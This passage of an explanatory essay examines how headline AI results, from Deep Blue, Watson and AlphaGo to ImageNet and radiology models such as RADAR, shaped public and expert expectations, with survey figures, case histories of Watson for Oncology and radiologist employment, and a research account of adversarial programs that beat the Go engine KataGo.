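In the Pew survey, 48% of respondents had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. These figures don't measure whether people have learned which tasks AI does badly, since someone can read about the records AI systems break without learning how often those systems make errors.

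Pew also asked how confident people were in their ability to use chatbots. Of all adults, 18% were extremely or very confident, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% had little or no confidence. Among users alone, more than a third were highly confident and about one in six had little or no confidence. A person could be good at getting answers from a chatbot and still overestimate their ability to tell when those answers are wrong.

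To find out how well people judge their own knowledge, researchers need to compare confidence with accuracy. They could ask people to predict a chatbot's answers to particular questions and say how sure they are, as a percentage. If people judge their knowledge well, about 80% of the predictions they are 80% sure of should be right. In the experiment with school mathematics questions, people's average prediction for ChatGPT was close to its actual score, but they had almost no idea which questions it would get right, which a national survey asking only for an overall rating would not have shown.

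Expertise in building AI needn't make people feel much more certain about questions outside that expertise. When Dreksler and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their forecasts about subjective experience in AI, the median was 51% for AI researchers and 52% for the public. Nobody can yet score those forecasts, so the similar medians don't show which group judges its own knowledge better.

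### Tracing a belief to a headline result

None of these surveys shows that a headline result caused anyone's belief. The closest evidence is a rise in the share of US adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated its questions with 7,613 people in the second half of September 2026. Park reports that this answer changed more than any other. With samples of this size, a five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

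ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 between the two rounds, so news of AI successes may have raised expectations. But the cause could equally have been something else people saw or used in those weeks, or a difference in who joined the online panel. Polls taken soon after a single famous event, such as the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion, have a similar problem, because people who followed the event may already have thought more highly of AI.

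Pollsters could test how news of an AI success affects people's estimates of what AI can do by showing a recent report to a random half of a national sample, then asking everyone how well the system would do on several tasks, some similar to the one in the news and others very different. If those who saw the report gave higher estimates for the very different tasks, this would show that they had generalized from the news. Comparing their estimates with the system's measured scores on those tasks would show whether they had generalized too far.

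## Game wins: Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone at it. He wrote that any program that good would have general intelligence. If invited to play, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and see it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to a single game.

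Hofstadter said in advance, more clearly than most people do, what a headline result would prove. In terms of Bayes' rule, he gave a narrow program almost no chance of beating the world chess champion, so a win by any program would be almost conclusive evidence of general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who shared Hofstadter's view then had to either credit Deep Blue with general intelligence or accept that a narrow program could win.

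### What Deep Blue could do

Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In three minutes it could search about 12 moves ahead along every line of play, counting each side's moves separately, and further along the most forcing lines. It scored the positions it reached using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king.

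Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team then redesigned how the machine scored positions, partly to fix faults those games had exposed, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. The features it used to score a position were built into its chips, so the engineers couldn't add a new one, even for chess, without making new hardware. According to Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Deep Blue couldn't even answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever be on a white one.

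Hofstadter had already changed his mind by February 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in a New York Times report that ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. In the same report, Herbert Simon, who had wrongly predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, said Deep Blue was thinking. The philosopher John Searle considered what it did no more important than a pocket calculator's arithmetic. They disagreed more about whether to call it "thinking" than about what else Deep Blue could do.

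It was right to change one's mind about chess after Deep Blue won, but someone who decides after every AI success that the task never needed intelligence will learn nothing from those successes. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, avoided this by arguing that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was narrow, not because it searched blindly, since any intelligent process will look mechanical once somebody explains it. McDermott settled on calling it "a little bit" intelligent. McDermott also admitted to having told students, on the basis of Kasparov's 1996 win, that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 15 months later.

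The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* recalls that some scientists hailed Deep Blue's win as a landmark on the way to a machine with human-level intelligence. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, says the underlying technology helped supercomputers with drug discovery and financial risk. That technology was fast parallel computing, which is useful for many kinds of calculation, whereas the chess knowledge was useful only for chess.

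By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his view of Deep Blue again. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed its victory first among the events that had overturned his lifelong belief that human-level AI was hundreds of years away, followed by Go, translation, and systems that answered hard questions and wrote poetry. He now thought AI might eclipse people in five years, or twenty, but had no way of knowing. Successes at several very different tasks, some by systems that could do many of them, are much better evidence of generality than one success at a board game, though the chess result itself was no stronger evidence in 2023 than in 1997.

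### How Watson answered a clue

IBM wanted another challenge as famous as Deep Blue's. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that it also had to be clearly relevant to the company's business, and they name health care among the possible uses. IBM chose *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show on which three contestants race to buzz in and answer clues on almost any subject. Contestants win a clue's dollar value for a right answer and lose the same amount for a wrong one.

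One example clue is "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Watson first identified the type of answer needed, a country. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for possible answers, without using the internet. For a typical clue it found several hundred, and a quick filter kept about 100.

Next, Watson put each candidate answer back into the clue and searched again for evidence, such as passages about Chile's border with Bolivia. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. Some compared the wording of the passage and the clue, while others checked dates, geography or the reliability of the source. Bolivia scored well on popularity because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news, but Argentina, the correct answer, scored better on geography and on support from the passages.

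Finally, a statistical model combined the scores into a confidence for each answer. The team had trained this model on old clues with known answers, so it had learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence when answering *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was above a threshold.

Watson's confidence threshold for answering mattered as much as its search for answers. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of clues right if they answered everything. One system's confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so it gets 40% of its attempts right however few clues it attempts. The other's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so if it attempts only the half of the clues with the highest scores, it gets 80% of those right. By 2010, Watson could answer 70% of clues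 and get about 85% of those right. In 100 clues, that would be about 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 passes.

A wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so answering breaks even at a 50% chance of being right. That figure ignores the state of the game, which Watson took into account. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Watson's threshold for answering shifted as the game went on.

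Watson won the televised Jeopardy! match in February 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Its best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category U.S. Cities, in the final round of the first game, where every contestant has to answer.

### What cancer care lacked

The day after Watson's victory, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was already exploring how to apply Watson's skills to "the rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia" (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). This inference from one task to another assumes that Watson had a skill with language that it could also use in a hospital, much as an educated person could.

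IBM's researchers had already tested a much smaller move. In 2010 they gave Watson's software questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation of systems that search text and answer questions. These were also factual questions, in simpler language than quiz clues. The software got 51% right at first and 67% after the team added components made for TREC and retrained the final model, which brought it nearly level with its accuracy on *Jeopardy!*. So the approach did carry over, but only after more work and with a supply of TREC questions whose answers were known. Medicine was much further from the quiz show than TREC was:

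| | *Jeopardy!* | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A sentence or two, written for a general audience | A patient's records, with abbreviations, shorthand and errors |
| Answer | Usually a name or fact recorded somewhere in print | A choice between treatments, often with little evidence for any of them |
| Past examples | Thousands of clues with agreed answers | Far fewer cases, on which good doctors may disagree |
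| When unsure | Stay silent at no direct cost | The patient still needs a decision |
| Cost of an error | The value of the clue | Possibly the patient's life |

The last two rows show why the threshold works less well in medicine. If a wrong treatment does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even confidence rises from 50% to 95%. Few of Watson's answers might reach that level, and it would give no answer in the cases where doctors most need help. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) reported one adjustment for medicine, listing all the possible diagnoses with a percentage for each. But those percentages are useful only if they are accurate, which requires the system to have learned from enough cases with known answers.

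The people who built Watson knew that adapting it to other fields would be difficult. Ferrucci and Brown (2012) wrote in *AdaptWatson* that moving it to a new field meant inventing new technologies, and that without enough data, developing general methods there would be very hard, if not impossible. Even exam-style questions about a patient needed another system, WatsonPaths, which Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues built to break a case into smaller questions that Watson could answer. According to Lohr, the scientist who led the project had warned colleagues to be careful about what they promised.

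### From MD Anderson to Watson for Oncology

Hospitals and IBM worked on two separate projects. In one, doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used Watson to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reports that the tool was meant to analyze the records of patients with leukemia or lung cancer to help doctors give treatment advice and match patients with clinical trials. The center shelved it after more than three years. An audit found that the project had cost $62.1 million and skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

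The other project became a commercial product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The fullest account is a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. One IBM sales representative claimed that the system could identify new approaches to treating cancer. The head of IBM's health division said that the amount of data, including millions of articles and studies, removed any bias that might come from relying on one hospital.

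Watson's treatment advice came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. About two dozen of them decided what patient information the system needed and which treatments it should recommend. The system searched the medical literature only for articles to show alongside its recommendations.

STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers prepare the system for bladder cancer. The doctors had to mark each treatment green for recommended, orange for an alternative or red for not recommended. They had little evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but still had to choose a color. Later sessions would add real cases from the hospital, but the system would still be trained on which treatments its doctors preferred, not on whether patients survived.

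Expanding and updating the system was also slow. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer. When new research changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, the doctors had to add the new literature and cases before the system's advice could change.

Some users didn't know where Watson's advice came from. A doctor at a Florida hospital told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation". A nurse at the same hospital spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. Watson suggested the chemotherapy that doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of the doctors found the accompanying articles reassuring but said he had learned nothing new from the system.

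### Agreement is not accuracy

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its advice matched that of a hospital's own doctors. STAT reported concordance ranging from 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. The Danish study led the hospital not to buy the system. At the time, no independent study had tested whether patients did better when doctors used the system, and almost all existing studies involved IBM staff or a paying customer.

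These figures don't measure accuracy, although the highest ones look like excellent exam scores. The system's advice came from doctors in New York, so a study in Denmark mainly measured how far Danish doctors agreed with them. A low figure could mean that the advice was bad, or that it was good but suited to a country with different drugs and guidelines. When the figure is high, the system may only be repeating what doctors already know, and both could be wrong.

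The scoring could also be generous. In a 2018 study of 638 breast cancer cases at a center in Bengaluru, India, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues reported 93% concordance, counting a match if the doctors' choice was either green or orange. If the system marked one of a patient's five possible treatments green, two orange and two red, a doctor who picked at random would agree with it 60% of the time. Doctors don't choose at random, but the example shows why 93% concordance isn't comparable with a score of 93% on a quiz that has one right answer per question.

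Concordance studies can also miss rare but dangerous errors. A system that gave dangerous advice to one patient in a hundred and matched the doctors on the rest would still score 99%. In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one case, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that he was an invented patient in a test, and nobody has shown that Watson's advice harmed a real one. According to the presentations, the errors arose because Watson was trained on a small number of such invented cases.

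By 2018 more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. IBM's health business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year without making a profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion, and the business was renamed Merative. Much of what IBM sold had come from companies it had bought, so the price is weak evidence of the cancer adviser's value.

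### Which part was a mistaken inference?

Several mistakes contributed to Watson's failure in cancer care, though it is often told as one story about hype. One way to separate their effects is to ask what would have happened if IBM and the hospitals had avoided each one.

Better management would have made the MD Anderson project cheaper and might have kept it going longer. The auditors criticized how the center bought services and said they were not judging whether the technology worked. The center also moved to a new records system, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it. But better management wouldn't have solved the problems that the project's leader, Lynda Chin, described to STAT. Teaching the machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which treatments worked for which kinds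 of patient.

Advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists could be valuable to a small hospital with none of its own, and doctors in India and Southeast Asia told STAT that the system saved time and helped more patients get good care. If the system had been marketed honestly, hospitals would have known they were buying these specialists' advice and could have decided whether the New York specialists' preferences suited their patients.

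It was a mistake to infer that a machine that had beaten the best people at a quiz must be close to giving expert medical advice. Vuori (2023) recalls that senior managers and the media claimed Watson would soon surpass the sharpest doctors at diagnosis. If they believed this, they were overgeneralizing, because published evidence already showed how much work a new field would need. But an advertisement shows what a company wants its customers to think, which may not be what its managers think. MD Anderson's spending doesn't prove that anyone made this inference either, since a hospital might choose IBM for its reputation without considering the quiz.

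The quiz win was also weak evidence of how well Watson for Oncology would work, because the two systems got their answers so differently. The *Jeopardy!* system ranked possible answers using evidence from text, while Watson for Oncology passed on treatment preferences that doctors had entered. Their most visible similarity was the name. People who trusted the cancer product because of *Jeopardy!* were generalizing from one system to another as well as from one task to another.

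For the same reason, the product's failure is poor evidence about AI in medicine generally. In *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio complains that coverage of Watson went from favorable to describing a failure, and he calls some of STAT's criticisms silly. His defense is too kind to a product that IBM sold around the world without a clinical trial. Still, anyone who concluded from Watson that computers couldn't answer medical questions was proved wrong within a few years by the exam scores of medical chatbots.

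### AlphaGo and the missing decade

Before AlphaGo, many experts underestimated how well computers could play Go, a board game with more possible sequences of moves than there are atoms in the universe. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the era. A few months earlier, most AI researchers would have said that a program able to beat the best players was about a decade away, according to *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016). Lee and other Go experts expected him to win all five games, according to *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), but AlphaGo won 4–1.

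The players had some evidence for their view. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, but Fan was much weaker than Lee, and AlphaGo's moves in those games didn't look good enough to beat a top professional. But AlphaGo had five months to improve between those games and its match against Lee.

The researchers had been wrong about which methods would work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Conn that they had assumed the techniques used for chess wouldn't work well for Go, and that a program would have to break the board into parts and combine its judgments, as people do. AlphaGo didn't have to break up the board. It used one neural network, trained at first on expert games, to suggest promising moves, and another, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, to estimate who was winning. A search used both networks to look ahead. Each of these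 ideas was at least a decade old, but nobody had combined them so well or with so much computing power.

Russell concluded that the techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". That was a fair inference, since the result had just refuted a specific belief about their limits. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, went further and told Conn that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. The evidence for this forecast was weaker, because the win showed that Go didn't need a new idea, but other tasks still might. DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that the match boded well for using AI on other problems, but that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

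AlphaGo's wins were a good guide to what AI could do in Go. Choi and colleagues studied 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, using a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the chance of winning. Before professionals had such programs, their average move lowered their chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or nearly a third. Unlike the hospitals that bought Watson, these players wanted the program for the task it had already been seen to do well.

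### South Korea's trillion won

The match was played in Seoul and had an unusually strong effect on South Korea. The day after the last game, Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock* told readers that AI was likely to help or replace people in other areas sooner than expected, and called for investment in research and for schools to prepare children for an age of AI. That week, the government announced it would spend one trillion won (then nearly $900 million) on AI over five years. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* also describes a plan to train 6,500 experts in new industries.

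Polls from the period can't show how much the AlphaGo match changed people's beliefs. In one British survey, 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey came out at about the same time as the match, so it is probably weak evidence of the result's effect. Korea Exposé later reported that nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to shrink the job market, and that 76% feared technological change would threaten their own jobs. Without answers to the same questions from before the match, those figures can't be attributed to AlphaGo.

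The idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" may also have led to the spending. The World Economic Forum had promoted this phrase for a wave of new technology just before the match. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, argues that "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were both so vague that people could use them to support plans for an AI-based society. Some of those who cited AlphaGo may therefore have already wanted the spending.

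The spending may not have been an overreaction. At 200 billion won a year, it was about 1% of the government's research budget. A government could think that amount worthwhile without believing that a Go program can run a factory, as long as it thought that the methods might matter elsewhere and that its own country was behind. The JoongAng editorial's prediction also turned out well, though mainly because of language models, which nobody could have foreseen from a Go match.

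### AlphaZero and the tasks that followed

Whether AlphaGo's win showed general ability depends on whether one means the program or its method. The program that beat Lee could only play Go, but the method has since been applied well beyond Go.

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It knew only the rules, started with random moves, and improved by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero was general in a way Deep Blue was not, since nobody had to write 8,000 chess features for it. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so training on one game did not improve its play in the others.

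A later program, MuZero, was not given the rules and also learned to play dozens of Atari video games. In 2022 AlphaTensor used the same approach to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers, by treating each step of the calculation as a move in a game. Related methods then produced results in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not an example of this approach, because it learned from known structures rather than by playing against itself.

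All these successes came on tasks, such as Go and multiplying numbers, where a computer can try something, score the attempt automatically, and repeat this millions of times. Choosing a cancer treatment doesn't allow this, because each attempt involves a patient and the result may take years. After AlphaGo's win in 2016, someone could reasonably have raised their estimate of AI's abilities a good deal for tasks that allow this kind of trial and error, but only slightly for other tasks.

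### An amateur beats the machine

Even for Go, AlphaGo's win was a less reliable guide to what AI can do than it seemed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods and is far stronger than any human. Their program played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and kept whatever worked. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

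The attacking program used a strategy that a decent human opponent would see through. It let KataGo surround some of its stones with a large ring, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the strategy and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

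The program that beat KataGo was bad at Go in general and lost to ordinary amateurs. This would almost never happen if each player had a single level of ability. Suppose the program beats KataGo 97% of the time, and KataGo beats an ordinary amateur 99% of the time. Under Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, with the opponent's ability replacing the problem's difficulty, the program should lose to the amateur only about three times in 10,000 games.

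So calling a program "superhuman at Go" accurately describes its results against people who play normally, but doesn't guarantee that it plays at that level in every position. The weakness hardly matters to a professional who uses the program to practice, but it would matter a great deal in a task where someone gains by making the system fail, such as detecting fraud. DeepMind never released the AlphaGo that beat Lee, so nobody outside the company could run the same test on it, but the trick also worked to some extent against other strong Go programs.

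KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from these attacks. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defenses helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won more than three-quarters of their games against each defended program, mostly with new versions of the ring.

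## Image recognition and the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In the years before AlphaGo, neural networks also became very good at labelling photographs. Several experts concluded from this that AI would soon replace radiologists.

The best-known test was ImageNet, an annual contest in which researchers trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had them sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program was counted as right if the correct category was among its five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples using many layers of simple calculations. It got about 15% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4%, and journalists reported that computers had overtaken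 people, who got about 5% wrong. The human figure came mainly from one researcher who had practiced on the categories, which included more than 100 breeds of dog.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, also look at images and name what they see. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* called medical images a natural fit for the technique used to recognize objects in pictures. According to *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), the hype peaked in 2016. That year an article in the New England Journal of Medicine predicted that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. The founder of Google's deep learning project expected AI to replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants.

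### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton made the most famous forecast at a conference in Toronto. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to a transcription on MRI Questions, a teaching website about medical imaging. He called it "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, since they would gain far more experience. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

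The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans hospitals would want, and what regulators and insurers would allow. Hinton's five-or-ten-year timeframe applied only to the prediction.

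Getting from ImageNet to the advice takes an argument like this:

1. Diagnosing disease from a scan is pattern recognition.
2. Neural networks excel at pattern recognition.
3. So, with enough scans to learn from, they will diagnose better than radiologists.
4. So hospitals will not need radiologists.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 41% sure that the whole argument works, which is too low to call its conclusion "completely obvious".

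### From dog breeds to diseases

The method carried over quite well from photographs to scans. Researchers could take a network already trained on ImageNet and train it further on X-rays. In 2018 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared such a network with nine radiologists on 420 chest X-rays. It did about as well as or better than the radiologists on 11 of 14 findings, and worse on the other three.

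But a radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan, and 14 findings are a small part of what can appear there. Langlotz cites a catalog with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and things visible on scans. ImageNet supplied about 1,200 examples of each category, but a disease that appears in one scan in 10,000 would appear only 40 times in a collection of 400,000 scans.

Most of the tools that companies later sold detect one condition in one type of image. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who explains that a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Using that many tools also produces more false alarms. If a hospital ran 50 tools on every scan, and each wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients, 92% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm, assuming the tools' errors were independent.

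Before the forecast that AI would replace radiologists, many clinics had bought software to help find breast cancer on mammograms, after US lawmakers provided extra payment for using it. Langlotz reports that the software had no appreciable effect on radiologists' accuracy, possibly because it raised so many false alarms that they learned to ignore it.

### Pneumonia at another hospital

A network can also do well on a test by learning something other than the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from hospitals in Indiana.

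They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital without looking at the X-rays | 0.861 |

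The pneumonia rates in the last row explain the result in the first. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of the NIH's, so a program could score 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. Networks can easily learn to do this, since one that the researchers trained to recognize the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time.

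The network was no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within Mount Sinai or the NIH than it was at an unfamiliar hospital. People often cite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as a sign that it got worse in the new setting, but the 0.931 was inflated. Anyone who saw only that figure would have overestimated the network everywhere.

The researchers checked this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was in the training data. When it was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from those hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on new X-rays from the two combined, but did no better on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

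Accuracy can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays scored 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another group drawn from the same institution over a longer period.

### When a radiologist and an AI disagree

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues tested whether radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone, as they might if each is better at different scans. In their experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others.

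When the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, they gave the prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their judgment, though both were often based on the same features of the image.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a suspicious shadow raises the chance to 50%. If the radiologist and the AI each had independent evidence this strong, Bayes' rule would put the chance at 90%. If both have only noticed the same shadow, the chance is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation in the second case will be far too confident.

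Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. That requires knowing in advance which will do better. Knowable Magazine quotes Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at a radiology technology company, on how hard it is to get radiologists to accept the AI whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong.

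Less experienced doctors may make the opposite mistake of trusting AI too much. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that doctors can safely delegate a task to AI only if they understand the task well enough to recognize the AI's errors. If AI does most of the routine reading, trainees may get too little practice to develop that understanding.

### One model for 146 findings

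As recently as November 2025, the paper *Pillar-0*, which introduced a broader model, said existing tools helped with only a small fraction of radiologists' tasks. Several research groups have since tried to build models that read a whole scan. The strongest result came from RADAR, a model that Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Hangzhou described in *Science* in September 2026. It looks for 146 findings in abdominal CT scans, which combine many X-ray images into detailed slices of the body.

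RADAR's developers trained it on more than 400,000 scans and the reports doctors had already written about them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Earlier attempts to match entire abdominal scans with entire reports had worked badly, because a small tumor is easily lost among so many organs. RADAR instead matches each organ with the part of the report that describes it, much as radiologists check one organ at a time.

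新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) gives RADAR's average AUC as 0.913 on the developers' own hospital data and about 0.895 at eight outside centers. The drop is much smaller than in the pneumonia study, though each outside center covered only some of the findings. RADAR was also more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals.

RADAR is some of the best evidence that Hinton was right about what neural networks would be able to do, although the article's headline begins with the claim that he was wrong. He had expected networks to outperform radiologists because they would get more experience. A senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read one abdominal CT, so reading 400,000 of them at 20 a day would take about 80 working years.

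RADAR still covers only part of what radiologists read. About a quarter of CT scans are of the abdomen, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, and RADAR reads only the abdominal scans taken with a contrast dye. It could also do badly on a few of the 146 findings despite a high average across them.

The developers also tested RADAR as an assistant. Their summary, *RADAR*, reports that the system raised the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of abnormalities they caught, by about 10%. 新智元 reports that it also cut their reading time by 31%. This looks better than Agarwal and colleagues' result, but doctors can raise their sensitivity by reporting more abnormalities, so the number of false alarms matters too. The hospital's head of radiology worries that young doctors who write expert-level reports with RADAR return to their old level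 without it, and wants them to read each scan first, then check their reading with the AI.

In *Astra*, another group (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports on CT scans of several parts of the body. According to the model's download page, *weight for Astra*, junior and mid-level radiologists drafted chest reports 30% faster with it at hospitals where nobody had adjusted it to local data.

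### More scans and better-paid radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be wrong. American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. It also cites a forecast by the American College of Radiology that the number of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years.

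Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48% above the 2015 figure, though inflation accounts for most of that increase. Fortune (2026) gives $571,000 for the same year. Some of the evidence for a shortage of radiologists is about other jobs. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners.

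Radiology jobs grew even though many AI tools were available. By May 2025, US regulators had approved more than 1,000 AI tools for medicine, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Approval doesn't mean that hospitals use a tool much or that it saves them work.

Reading images also takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Gans. They spend the rest supervising scans, deciding how to perform them, discussing results with other doctors and patients, and teaching. If this other work grows in line with the number of scans, then

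radiologists needed = current number × (1 + g) × (1 − r × s)

Here g is the growth in scans, r is the share of radiologists' time spent reading them, and s is the share of reading time that AI saves. If r is one-third and s is 31%, as in the RADAR test, hospitals would need 10% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. Growth of about 11% in scans would cancel that out.

Even if AI did all the reading, hospitals would need two-thirds as many radiologists for their other work. They would need as many as today if the number of scans rose by 50%, but 17% fewer if it rose by only 25%.

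### Ability, jobs or timing

Hinton now says he was "way early". In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. At a trade fair in Berlin that month, he said AI would be able to replace radiologists in about five years, the same interval he had given in 2016, though radiologists would be doing other things, according to heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

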